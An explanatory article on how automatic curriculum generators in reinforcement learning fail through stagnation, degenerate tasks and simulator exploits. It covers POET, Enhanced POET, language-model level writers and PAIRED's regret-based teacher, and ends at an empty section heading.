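# How automatic curriculum generators fail: stagnation, degenerate tasks and simulator exploits

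## What is an automatic curriculum generator, and how can it fail?

An automatic curriculum generator is a program that selects or invents training tasks for a learning system and adjusts them as the system improves. The idea comes from schooling, where pupils learn arithmetic before algebra. In machine learning, researchers first arranged such sequences by hand. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to 1985, when Selfridge and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart, starting with long, light poles and gradually moving to shorter, heavier ones. An automatic curriculum generator would choose each new pole based on how well the controller was doing.

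Most of these generators are used for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI's tutorial chapter *Part 1* defines the basic terms. At each step, a learner receives an observation of its environment and chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. The environment then changes, and the learner receives a reward, a number that rates the new situation. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many systems discount rewards so that later ones count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

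### The loop between teacher and learner

One example is a maze on a ten-by-ten grid. The learner moves one cell at a time, sees only nearby cells, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal before time runs out. Those rules are fixed, but the designer leaves open which cells are walls, where the learner starts and where the goal is. These open choices are the free parameters, and each setting of them gives one level. If the start and the goal are in different cells and each of the other 98 cells is either wall or floor, there are about 3 × 10³³ levels.

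In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) gave the name unsupervised environment design (UED) to the problem of having a program choose a learner's training environments. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, and the program chooses settings that suit the learner's current policy. The program is usually called the teacher, and the learner the student.

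In each round of the loop, the teacher produces a batch of levels, the learner plays episodes on them, and training updates the learner's policy. The teacher then scores the levels based on the results (which goals the learner reached and what returns it earned) and uses the scores to choose the next batch. The teacher must keep updating the scores because a maze that was useful earlier in training may no longer be useful once the learner solves it every time.

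Teachers create new levels in different ways. Some are neural networks that train alongside the learner and build each maze piece by piece. Others generate mazes at random, then keep and replay those with high scores. A variant of this method also makes small random changes to the mazes it has kept. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these methods. More recently, researchers have used language models as teachers. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model uses the learner's performance on an earlier level to write code for a new one. *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the model being trained choose how many maps of each size a maze generator produces, what fraction of cells are holes, and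 how often one traveller must wait for another to pass.

Whatever the method, the teacher specifies each level with an encoding, a description that the software uses to build the level. In the ten-by-ten maze, the encoding is a list of a little over a hundred numbers. Mitsides and colleagues use program code, which can change a level's rules as well as its layout.

Besides scenery, a teacher can vary starting positions, goals, reward functions and opponents, according to Portelas and colleagues. They count self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, as a curriculum because each new opponent changes the task. The same loop now runs on text, with a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. One language model may fill both roles. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), as described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the model writes reasoning tasks as code, the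 computer runs the code to determine the correct answer, and the solver's success rate guides what the proposer writes next.

### Why not make the tasks by hand, or at random?

Wang, Lehman and colleagues point out in *Enhanced POET* (2020) that a learner gains nothing from more training on a task it has already solved. If tasks are made by hand, a person then has to think of another. A fixed collection of tasks also doesn't get harder as the learner improves. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that training on tasks far too hard for the learner becomes unstable or fails to converge, while training on tasks it finds easy soon stops helping.

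The other complaint is cost. A training environment for a language model that uses tools may need working software, a task description and a reliable way to check the result. *AutoGym* (2026) calls such environments expensive to build and static once built. Chen and colleagues describe a manual routine in which practitioners read failure logs between training stages, guess the model's weaknesses and redesign the environment to match. This takes expert time at every stage, and it gets harder as the training systems grow.

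Random generation takes far less work. Its standard form is domain randomisation, which draws levels at random and needs no feedback from the learner. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to transfer skills from simulation to real hardware. They varied the appearance of simulated images so widely that the real world might look like one more variation. Domain randomisation remains the baseline that any more sophisticated generator has to beat.

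Its weakness is easy to see in the maze. If only a few wall cells are scattered at random, the learner can step around them. If each cell is a wall with probability one half, a goal away from the edge has walls on all four sides in one level out of sixteen (unless the start is right next to it), and many other goals are cut off by walls further out. Random placement rarely produces the long corridors and dead ends that would teach a learner to search. Mead and colleagues give a clearer example, a maze that contains a door and a key. In most random layouts the learner can reach the goal by another route, so it needs neither the door nor the key. It has the most to learn from the few layouts in which the door blocks the only route.

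### Success rate, learnability and regret

To do better than choosing levels at random, a teacher needs a score for how useful each level is. The simplest quantity to base that score on is the success rate p, the fraction of attempts in which the learner solves the level.

Levels with a success rate p near 1 offer the learner little that is new, and levels with p near 0 almost never produce a success to learn from. Learnability, defined as p(1 − p), is low in both cases. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains the formula as the product of p, the chance that an attempt yields a positive experience, and 1 − p, the most by which the learner could still improve.

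| Success rate, p | Room to improve, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is highest for levels the learner solves half the time and falls equally as the success rate moves toward 0% or 100%. It is also the variance of a single attempt that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is. This inconsistency matters directly in training language models. GRPO, a widely used algorithm whose formulas Li and colleagues set out, samples a group of answers to one problem and credits each answer according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the rewards give the model no indication of how to change.

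Learnability can be measured only on tasks with a clear success or failure, and it doesn't reflect why the learner is inconsistent. For example, if a coin toss inside the simulator decides whether the goal opens, p stays at 0.5 and the level keeps the top score, even though practice won't help.

Regret asks how much better the learner could have done. It is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the learner gets:

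regret = U(best policy for this level) − U(learner's policy),

where U stands for expected return. Suppose the maze has no discount and the best policy always reaches the goal. The best return is then 1, the learner's average return is p, and regret equals 1 − p, the middle column of the table. With a discount, regret also registers slowness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, works out that at a discount factor of 0.99 a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after 15 steps and about 0.84 after 17. A learner that always reaches the goal in 17 steps where 15 would do has a perfect success rate and a regret of a little under 0.02.

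Regret and learnability differ most at p = 0. If the goal is sealed off, the best possible return is also 0, so regret is 0. If a path exists but the learner has never found it, regret is 1, the maximum. Learnability is 0 in both cases. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore favour the hardest solvable mazes, while one that maximises learnability will skip them until the learner occasionally solves them. Which is better depends partly on whether a learner can learn anything from a level it always fails. It also depends on whether the teacher can compute regret, since the formula requires the best policy on every level, and having those policies would leave little need for training.

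### Three ways to go wrong

Stagnation means the generator keeps running but no longer produces tasks that teach the learner anything new. In the maze example, the generator keeps producing new layouts long after the learner has mastered a search routine that solves all of them.

A degenerate curriculum scores well on the teacher's objective even though its tasks are impossible, trivial, repetitive or ill-posed. For example, a teacher rewarded whenever the learner fails might surround the goal with walls on every level, so that the learner can't reach it.

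An exploit is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the simulator, the rules or the scoring. For example, if the collision code leaves a gap where two walls meet, the learner may slip through it and reach the goal without finding a path around the walls.

The three failures differ in which score, if any, is misleading. In a simulator exploit, the learner's return is high even though it lacks the intended skill. In a degenerate curriculum, the teacher's score is misleading. In a stagnant system, the scores may be accurate and the mazes may all be valid, so the failure is only noticed when someone tests the learner on something else or sees that its abilities have stopped growing. Stagnation and degeneracy can overlap, because a teacher that keeps repeating itself will eventually have nothing left to teach.

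### Where the fault can lie

Stagnation, degenerate tasks and simulator exploits are symptoms, and each can have several causes. The fault can lie in the space of possible tasks, the teacher's objective, the teacher's estimate of that objective, or the simulator or checker that determines what counts as success.

A teacher can only generate tasks that its parameters can describe. If they set only the walls, start and goal of a maze, the teacher can't create a locked door, so it can't teach the use of keys. Wang and colleagues saw this limit in POET, a 2019 system that built obstacle courses for a two-legged walker from a handful of numbers such as stump height and gap width. A richer encoding allows more kinds of tasks but may make the useful ones harder to find, as the maze with the key suggests.

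A curriculum is meant to improve the learner's performance on a set of target tasks after training has ended. Portelas and colleagues state this as the formal goal but note that it is difficult to optimise directly, so teachers optimise substitutes such as the learner's recent progress or the diversity of its tasks. Every substitute can diverge from the goal. The clearest example is a minimax adversary, a teacher rewarded only for lowering the learner's return, which can maximise its reward by generating impossible levels. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* distinguishes three requirements of a good curriculum for programming models: the tasks must be valid, the model must be able to learn from them, and they must exercise abilities it will need later. A teacher that maximises learnability targets the second requirement but does not directly address the third.

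A sound objective is of little use if the teacher measures it badly. Teachers estimate success rates from a limited number of attempts. A learner with a true success rate of 0.1 on a level will fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, and the teacher will then treat the level as impossible. Regret is harder to measure because the best achievable return is usually unknown. Teachers substitute another value for it, such as a second learner's return on the same level or the highest return so far. Rutherford and colleagues argue that the common substitutes correlate more closely with success rate than with regret, which would steer a teacher meant to find weaknesses towards levels the learner has already mastered.

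Last, the simulator or checker decides whether an attempt succeeded, and every score described above depends on its result. In a maze, this is the code that detects walls and goals. For language models, it may be a set of tests or a stored answer, and if the same model wrote both the problem and the answer, a mistake in either may go unnoticed. *AutoGym* identifies two problems with tasks that a language model writes in a single pass. They are hard to verify reliably, and they often only look difficult because the wording is convoluted, so models of similar ability can still solve them.

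A fault in one of these places can look like a fault in another. Mitsides and colleagues work with Craftax, a game that gives small rewards for things like gathering resources and eating food. A learner can collect those rewards on any level and ignore the goal the teacher designed the level for. Its success rate then stays low, and the level looks too hard to the teacher even though the learner has hardly tried it. Making the levels easier would not fix this, because the fault is in the scoring. Mitsides and colleagues instead add a bonus for completing the level's goal, set to at least twice the return that the learner recently achieved in the full game, so that the goal outweighs the smaller rewards.

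## Why does the supply of new tasks run out?

The best-documented case of stagnation is POET. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a program that would keep generating harder obstacle courses, and walkers that could cross them, for as long as the space of courses and the computing budget allowed. A year later the same group ran it for longer, and by their count it stopped producing anything new about a third of the way through the run.

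### How POET builds its obstacle courses

The learner is a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. A small neural network receives 24 readings, ten of them from rangefinders that sense the terrain, and drives the motors in the walker's hips and knees. The walker gains reward for moving forward, loses a little for tilting its body and straining its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls, which ends the episode. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

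POET keeps a population of pairs, each with one course and one agent (a network that controls a walker). A run begins with a single pair, a flat course and an agent with random weights. In every iteration, each agent trains for one step on its own course. The training method, evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's network and moves the weights towards the alterations that scored well.

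At intervals, POET also makes new courses by mutating existing ones. Each course is encoded as a short list of numbers, and mutation changes this list at random.

| Parameter | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height (a range) | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width (a range) | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height (a range) | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
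| Surface roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

The program draws the size of each stump, gap and step from the given range. It also stores the random seed so it can rebuild the same course later.

POET lets a course produce offspring only once its agent scores 200 or more on it. It makes up to 512 mutated copies of the eligible courses, gives each one a copy of its parent's agent, and applies the minimal criterion, which requires the agent to score between 50 and 300 on the new course. The lower limit removes courses that are currently too hard, and the upper limit removes those that are too easy. An earlier algorithm, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a new maze only if an existing solver could complete it. POET is more permissive because a course that no agent can finish still qualifies if its agent makes some progress on it.

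POET then ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's encoding and the five nearest encodings among all courses admitted so far in the run, including retired ones. Working down the ranking, POET tries the other agents on each course and checks the minimal criterion again, since a course that suits the parent's agent may be trivial for another agent. It stops when it has admitted its quota. If the population then exceeds its limit (20 pairs in the main experiments), POET retires the oldest pairs to an archive.

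POET also moves agents between courses. It regularly tests every agent on the other agents' courses, both as it is and after one step of training there, and if a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it. In one run, the agent on the flat starting course learned to shuffle forward without standing up. At iteration 400 POET created a copy of that course with small stumps, where the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175 the upright walker transferred back to the flat course and eventually scored 349 there, while the shuffling walker reached only 309 given the same amount of computation. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each main run succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses in their hardest category, which combines stumps of at least 2.4 units, gaps of at least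 6 and roughness of at least 4.5.

### Why a short list of numbers runs out

At first, POET works as intended. All three main runs in 2019 solved courses in the hardest category. Walkers trained from scratch on POET's courses did much worse. On three courses with a single type of obstacle each, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. POET's agents scored above 230 on all three.

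The encoding limits the supply of new tasks because its many possible courses differ mostly in degree. If each end of the stump range can take any of the 26 values from 0 to 5, there are 351 possible ranges, and the same is true of gaps. Stumps and gaps alone therefore give about 123,000 combinations, before roughness and stairs. But a walker that can jump a gap of 4 units may need only a little more practice to jump one of 4.4, and beyond some width its body cannot jump the gap. The useful courses lie between those that the walkers have mastered and those that no walker of this build could cross, and fewer remain as the walkers master harder ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledged in the 2019 paper that POET could eventually "max out" the difficulty because the settings had maximum values, and that the fixed body restricted which obstacles an agent could ever overcome.

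POET's novelty score does not reveal when a run has used up its obstacles, because POET calculates it from the same numbers that encode each course. If two courses differ only in their maximum stump height, 1 unit in one and 1.4 in the other, their distance is 0.4 whether the taller stumps require a new way of moving or the walker steps over both in the same way. POET also admits the most novel candidates without requiring a minimum score, so it can fill its quota even when every candidate is nearly a copy of an old course.

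### Counting courses that are new

Detecting stagnation requires a count of new tasks that doesn't depend on how they are encoded. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment must pass the minimal criterion when tested against every agent from the run, including archived ones, so one that an archived agent already handles easily doesn't count. An agent in the run must also eventually solve the environment, which excludes impossible ones.

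A rising ANNECS count means the system is still creating problems its past agents hadn't mastered, and then solving them. If the count goes flat, the system has stagnated. ANNECS doesn't measure whether the new problems are worth learning, but it made it possible to compare generators.

Wang and colleagues compared the original POET with their improved version, Enhanced POET, over 60,000 iterations and plotted the median of five runs. The two systems began at a similar pace, but the original's curve went flat after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's curve rose somewhat more slowly after 30,000 but was still rising at 60,000. The main runs in the 2019 paper lasted at most 25,200 iterations, so a plateau that began near 20,000 would have been hard to spot.

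### Landscapes drawn by networks

Enhanced POET replaces the list of numbers with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The first networks have no hidden nodes and tend to produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations then change the weights and add nodes and connections, which makes the ground more irregular. There is no list of obstacle types, and in theory a large enough network can produce any landscape at any resolution.

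The old novelty measure no longer works with this encoding, because two CPPNs may have different numbers of nodes and there is no obvious way to compute a meaningful distance between them. Wang and colleagues instead compare courses by how agents perform on them, using a measure called PATA-EC ("performance of all transferred agents environment characterization"). POET runs every active and archived agent on a course and records the scores. It clips very low and very high scores, since they indicate only that an agent has failed outright or is already competent. It then replaces each score with the agent's rank, scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

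Suppose that on flat ground agent A does best, B comes second and C comes last, because C walks with one leg raised and wastes energy. A second course with gentle bumps produces the same order, so its distance from the flat course is zero, however different the two look. On a third course with high stumps, C's raised leg carries it over the obstacles and the order reverses. The ranks of A, B and C are (0.5, 0, −0.5) on the flat course and (−0.5, 0, 0.5) on the stump course, so the distance between the two courses is √2, or about 1.41. PATA-EC thus counts the stumps as a new kind of challenge without any information about what a stump is. It needs a varied population, because few courses would change the order of agents that all walked in the same way.

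On the old encoding, POET needed 82.4 per cent more training steps with the more general measure, PATA-EC, than with the hand-designed one to reach the same diversity and difficulty. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the hand-designed measure suited those obstacle courses about as well as any measure could, and would not have worked with CPPNs.

The ANNECS comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the plateau, because Enhanced POET changed the encoding, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together. Under the new transfer rule, an agent from another course must beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. Tests of single changes provide some indirect evidence. On the old encoding, PATA-EC (the new novelty measure) produced the same range of courses with more computation, and the new transfer rule produced a similar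 range with about 80 per cent of the computation. Neither change widened the range, as one would expect if the encoding was the main constraint. But these tests measured difficulty and diversity for a given amount of computation, not whether ANNECS would keep rising. The reverse test, using CPPN landscapes with the old novelty measure, is hard to set up because that measure compares hand-picked numbers that a CPPN doesn't have.

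### Is Enhanced POET running out too?

Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown after 30,000 iterations to training time. A course can be used to generate new ones only after an agent reaches a set score on it. As courses get harder, agents need more training to reach that score, so new courses appear less often. The paper does not include the data behind this explanation.

Other results are consistent with this. In the 2019 experiments, POET took an average of 638 iterations to solve an course in the easiest of three difficulty categories, 1,180 in the middle one and 2,178 in the hardest, although those courses used the old encoding. For Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and tried to solve them with two standard training algorithms, first directly and then with a hand-made curriculum that gradually raised the terrain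 from flat ground to its full height. With the same computing budget as POET, these methods solved the early courses but fell far behind on the middle and late ones. The later courses were therefore harder to learn, and the rise in ANNECS was more than an accumulation of easy variants.

Even so, Wang and colleagues argue that in such a simple world the generator will eventually be unable to invent new obstacle courses that the walker could physically cross, and ANNECS would then stop rising. They attribute this limit to the domain and call the algorithm itself "arguably unbounded". An experiment on obstacle courses can't settle that second claim, because doing so would take a domain that doesn't run out first.

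### Can the learner be the limit?

According to the 2019 paper, POET's search could stagnate if the courses stopped getting more complex, or if the agents got stuck and failed courses that are solvable. ANNECS would also stop rising if the agents got stuck, because a course counts only after some agent has solved it. A larger task space wouldn't help a learner that had reached its limit.

*Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the size of the agent's network limits Enhanced POET. It compared two fixed networks, one with two hidden layers of 40 nodes and one with two layers of 20, with networks that could add nodes and connections during training. The small fixed network solved fewer than 80 courses in its entire run, far fewer than the large one. Only the size of the network differed between these two versions, so this is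 fairly direct evidence that a small network can limit the system.

The large fixed network kept up with the growing ones at first. After about 13,000 iterations, its ANNECS rose more slowly, while that of the best version with growing networks kept rising at a steady rate. Nasir and colleagues conclude that a fixed network eventually lacks the capacity for harder courses, and that enlarging it would only postpone the stagnation.

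Some of their other results fit this explanation less well. The best version had the fewest nodes for most of the experiment, while another version with growing networks added nodes much faster and still slowed down slightly. The main difference between the two was the transfer rule. In the version that slowed, a transfer replaced all the networks on the target course. In the best version, it replaced only one group of similar networks, and Nasir and colleagues found that the agents in this version tried a wider range of actions. Versions with random transfer or no transfer did poorly even though their networks could grow. The growing networks also used a different training algorithm from the fixed ones, so growth was not the only difference between them.

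Each method had only two runs because a single run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours, and the best version took about three times as long as Enhanced POET. The study makes a good case that the learner can be the limiting factor, but it remains unclear whether a lack of capacity slowed the larger network. All the walkers also had the same body, which growing the network would not change.

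### Levels written by language models

A CPPN can draw any landscape, but it can't add a moving platform or change the goal. Language models can describe a much wider range of tasks. *LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) replaced the CPPN with a language model and kept the rest of the loop. The learners were simulated soft robots in worlds made of small blocks. Aki and colleagues built example worlds by hand, wrote a caption for each, and used the pairs to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn a description into a grid of characters standing for blocks. To mutate a world, the system gave the model either the same description again or an altered one.

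Over 100 rounds, the language model produced 97 distinct worlds and the CPPN version 95. The loop made one new world per round, so these totals mostly reflect the length of the run. Aki and colleagues also trained agents on each world separately, with no transfer from other worlds, and measured how much better the agents from the POET loop did. The average advantage was 1.11 ± 0.42 with the language model and 0.83 ± 0.42 with CPPNs, making the first 34 per cent larger. Aki and colleagues take this as a sign of more diverse worlds, but they describe the uncertainty as high, and the two ranges overlap heavily. Even if the language model's worlds were more varied, the experiment doesn't show whether the supply would last, because a generator could achieve a high average gain over a fixed number of rounds and still stop producing new worlds later.

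*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write each level as a Python program. The program sets up the world and defines how it changes, what earns reward and when the episode ends. In principle, such code can describe any task that a computer can simulate. But when the number of possible tasks is infinite, the system needs some way to choose which ones to learn next, a problem described in *OMNI* (2023), the work that OMNI-EPIC extends. A generator could keep moving a goal slightly to the left or right forever, and each new position might be learnable without being worth learning.

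OMNI-EPIC makes this choice using a language model and an archive of the tasks that agents have learned or failed. The model is given a few similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one. In a second request, a language model judges whether the proposal is interesting compared with its nearest neighbours in the archive. If it is, a simulated robot trains on the task, starting from an agent that has learned something similar. If the robot fails, the model revises the task, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward.

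Faldor and colleagues tested the variety of tasks and the persistence of progress in separate experiments. To test variety, they ran the generator for 200 iterations without training any agents and assumed that every task could be learned. The tasks ranged from kicking balls to delivering objects and crossing moving platforms, although some clusters were variations on one theme, such as fetching an object and bringing it back. Language models that write text problems for themselves also tend to repeat themselves. To measure variety, they converted each task's description and code into numbers, reduced these to two dimensions, and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. Over three repeats, the full system filled significantly more cells than versions without the archive or without the judgement of interestingness. All of these versions wrote code, so the difference came from how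 they selected tasks, and an expressive encoding was not enough by itself.

The grid has the same weakness as the original POET's novelty score, because it measures differences between task descriptions, and two programs can look quite different but require the same skill. This run had no learner, so the grid also can't show whether one would have kept up with the new tasks.

To test whether new tasks keep coming, Faldor and colleagues did five shorter runs with real training. They counted tasks with a stricter version of ANNECS, in which a language model must also judge a task interesting compared with those already solved. The count rose "for as long as we could afford to run it", but the runs were short. In the one that the paper shows in detail, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1 more. Wang and colleagues' family tree of courses shows only the first 100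 from a single Enhanced POET run. The original POET's count also rose steadily before it stopped, so an early rise is weak evidence against a later plateau. Faldor and colleagues' count also relies on automatic checks of success, which agreed with human evaluations 72.7 per cent of the time in a study with 50 participants.

OMNI-EPIC is also limited by its domain. Its programs run in one physics simulator, and its experiments used a robot with six possible actions. Faldor and colleagues name the simulator as the main remaining restriction and suggest letting the language model modify it or write a new one.

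### Generated worlds and fixed targets

A more radical way to enlarge the task space is to replace the hand-written simulator with a world model, a neural network that learns to generate environments. Bruce and colleagues introduced one for game environments, Genie, in 2024. Faldor and colleagues point out that this work creates levels but doesn't train agents in them or adjust the difficulty to an agent's progress. Without such a curriculum, the variety of Genie's worlds doesn't show whether a learner would keep improving.

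Mitsides and colleagues (2026) avoid learned worlds. Their levels are written in code and run on Craftax's existing engine, which guarantees consistent rules. They also give up the aim of endless novelty. Every generated level is meant to make the learner better at the full game, which takes up a fixed 20 per cent of the training budget.

Earlier methods stagnated in Craftax, which generates its worlds procedurally, long before they had exhausted its challenges, and they never succeeded at its late-game combat tasks. The learner lacked intermediate tasks leading up to those fights. Mitsides and colleagues therefore generate new levels to fill the gaps in the sequence. Their program picks a level that the learner solves at least half the time, but only if the learner does not yet solve any variation of it at least a quarter of the time. The language model then writes another variation of that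 level.

With this curriculum, the learner's average return in the full game was 17 per cent higher than with the strongest earlier method, and it had some success at late-game combat. This is better evidence of useful variety than a count of different-looking tasks, because the generator didn't write the game used as the test. But the result covers only one game with a fixed set of achievements, and a higher return doesn't rule out a later plateau. Mitsides and colleagues also found that language models with better reasoning ability produced better curricula, so a learner may now stop improving because the model can't devise the next step.

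## Why do adversarial teachers build impossible tasks?

A generator that can produce endless levels may still produce ones that teach nothing, as a minimax adversary does when it builds impossible levels. Such adversaries have long been used in robust control, where engineers train a controller against the worst disturbances they can produce so that it will cope with milder ones. This approach fails when the adversary can make success impossible.

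### A choice of three mazes

Suppose a teacher can build only three mazes. An attempt scores 0 if it never reaches the goal and up to 1 if it gets there quickly. The learner and a second agent that trains alongside it each make several attempts on every maze. The table gives the learner's average score and the second agent's best score.

| Maze | Learner's average | Second agent's best | Minimax adversary's reward | Estimated regret |
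|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The minimax adversary gets the highest reward by walling off the goal. A teacher rewarded with regret, estimated here as the second agent's score minus the learner's, gets its highest reward from the hard maze. It gets no reward from the other two mazes because both agents score the same on each.

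The walled-off maze also halts training, because the learner has no successes to learn from. The adversary already earns the highest possible reward, so it has no incentive to build anything else. A more capable learner would not help, because the learner's return alone doesn't show whether a maze is impossible or just too hard for this learner.

One remedy is to limit the adversary by hand, for instance by capping how hard it can push a simulated robot. POET's minimal criterion similarly rejects courses where the agent scores too low. Both approaches require a person to choose a threshold. Asymmetric self-play, an earlier method that Dennis and colleagues discuss, doesn't need one. One agent demonstrates a task and a second agent must repeat it, so the task is solvable in principle. But both agents act in an existing environment, so the method can't build new mazes.

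### How PAIRED estimates regret

Dennis and colleagues turned the second agent into a general method called PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three policies together. The protagonist is the learner that the developer wants to train. The antagonist is a second learner, and its returns indicate what is achievable on a level. The adversary builds the levels. PAIRED estimates regret as

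regret ≈ (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's average return),

with both figures taken over several attempts at the same level. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each make several attempts at it.
3. The program computes the regret from their returns.
4. Training updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase regret, and the protagonist to reduce it.

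A walled-off maze gives the adversary no reward, because the antagonist fails there too. The adversary needs a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't solve reliably. Its reward is based on the antagonist's best attempt, so one success is enough to show that a maze is solvable. Dennis and colleagues found that this also made the reward less noisy. But if both agents solve a maze half the time, the antagonist's best return will probably be 1 and the protagonist's average about 0.5, so the estimated gap between them is positive even though neither agent is better.

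Dennis and colleagues also tried training the two agents on the environment's ordinary reward, so that only the adversary optimised regret. The agents then learned to solve more complex mazes. A likely reason is that an agent's regret depends partly on the other agent's attempts, which it can neither observe nor control.

Regret might seem to favour the hardest solvable maze, but a bonus for efficiency reverses this. In the maze experiments, reaching the goal at step M, with a limit of T steps, earns

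reward = 1 − 0.9 × M/T.

Suppose the limit is 250 steps and the protagonist fails two mazes, earning 0 in both. The antagonist solves one in 25 steps, earning 0.91, and the other in 200 steps, earning 0.28. The adversary's reward is therefore over three times as high for the easier maze, and its best choice is the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. When the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the regret shrinks and the adversary has to find a harder one. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond a pupil's current ability. Without the speed bonus, both mazes would be worth 1 and the adversary would gain nothing by starting with the easier one.

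### What the theorems guarantee

PAIRED's theory comes from the study of decisions under ignorance, in which someone must choose an action without knowing how likely each outcome is. Dennis and colleagues match three ways of choosing levels to classic rules for such decisions. Domain randomisation follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. A minimax adversary follows Wald's maximin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case. PAIRED approximates Savage's minimax regret rule, which picks the action with the smallest maximum regret.

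Under Theorem 1, a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level if two conditions hold. Some policy must solve every solvable level, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than both the spread of rewards among successes and the spread among failures. A policy that fails a solvable level then has a regret of at least this gap, while the policy that solves every solvable level always has a smaller regret, so the failing policy can't minimise the maximum regret.

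Two small examples in the paper show that the other two rules offer no such guarantee. The first example has two levels, and no policy can solve the second level. One policy earns 0 on both levels, while another earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects the policy that never succeeds, because its worst result is 0 rather than −1. But that policy's largest regret is 100, while the other policy's is 1.

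The second example has five levels. One policy earns 75 on all of them, which counts as success. Five other policies each earn 100 on four levels and fail the remaining one with 0. Averaged over random levels, the unreliable policies score 80 and the reliable one 75, so training for the best average favours a policy that fails one level in five. Minimax regret selects the reliable policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

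The reward in the maze experiments does not meet Theorem 1's conditions. Successes earn between 0.1 and nearly 1, a spread of about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A minimax regret policy could therefore fail some very long mazes to finish short ones faster. A smaller speed bonus would fix this. With a reward of 1 − 0.4 × M/T, successes would earn between 0.6 and 1, so the gap between failure and the slowest success would be 0.6, which exceeds the spread of 0.4.

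Theorem 2 shows that PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax regret policy if two assumptions hold. The first is that the three policies are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could improve its own result by changing alone. The second is that the adversary and the antagonist are coordinated, meaning that no joint change of level and antagonist policy would increase the regret. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as a single player, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game, and applies the standard minimax theorem.

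Without coordination, the three policies can settle into an equilibrium in which none of them improves. Suppose neither learner can navigate, and the adversary builds only mazes with the goal walled off. Both learners fail, so the regret is 0. Neither learner can gain by learning to navigate, because the goal is unreachable, and the adversary can't gain by opening the maze, because both learners would still fail. The regret would increase only if the adversary opened the maze and the antagonist also learned to cross it.

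Dennis and colleagues prove only that, without coordination, the protagonist at equilibrium does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This guarantee is weak if the antagonist performs poorly. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that, in practice, the adversary can't teach the protagonist anything more if the antagonist stops improving.

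The experimental evidence on coordination is mixed. Dennis and colleagues tested two versions of PAIRED with no fixed antagonist, in which the best performer on each maze took that role. Both did worse than the original, though better than minimax training and domain randomisation on difficult test mazes. Gur and colleagues found the opposite with agents that filled in forms and booked flights on generated websites. The original PAIRED failed to learn, and a version that measured regret against whichever of two agents did better performed considerably better. Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium, and training can stall even when the teacher measures regret exactly.

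### Mazes and a hopping robot

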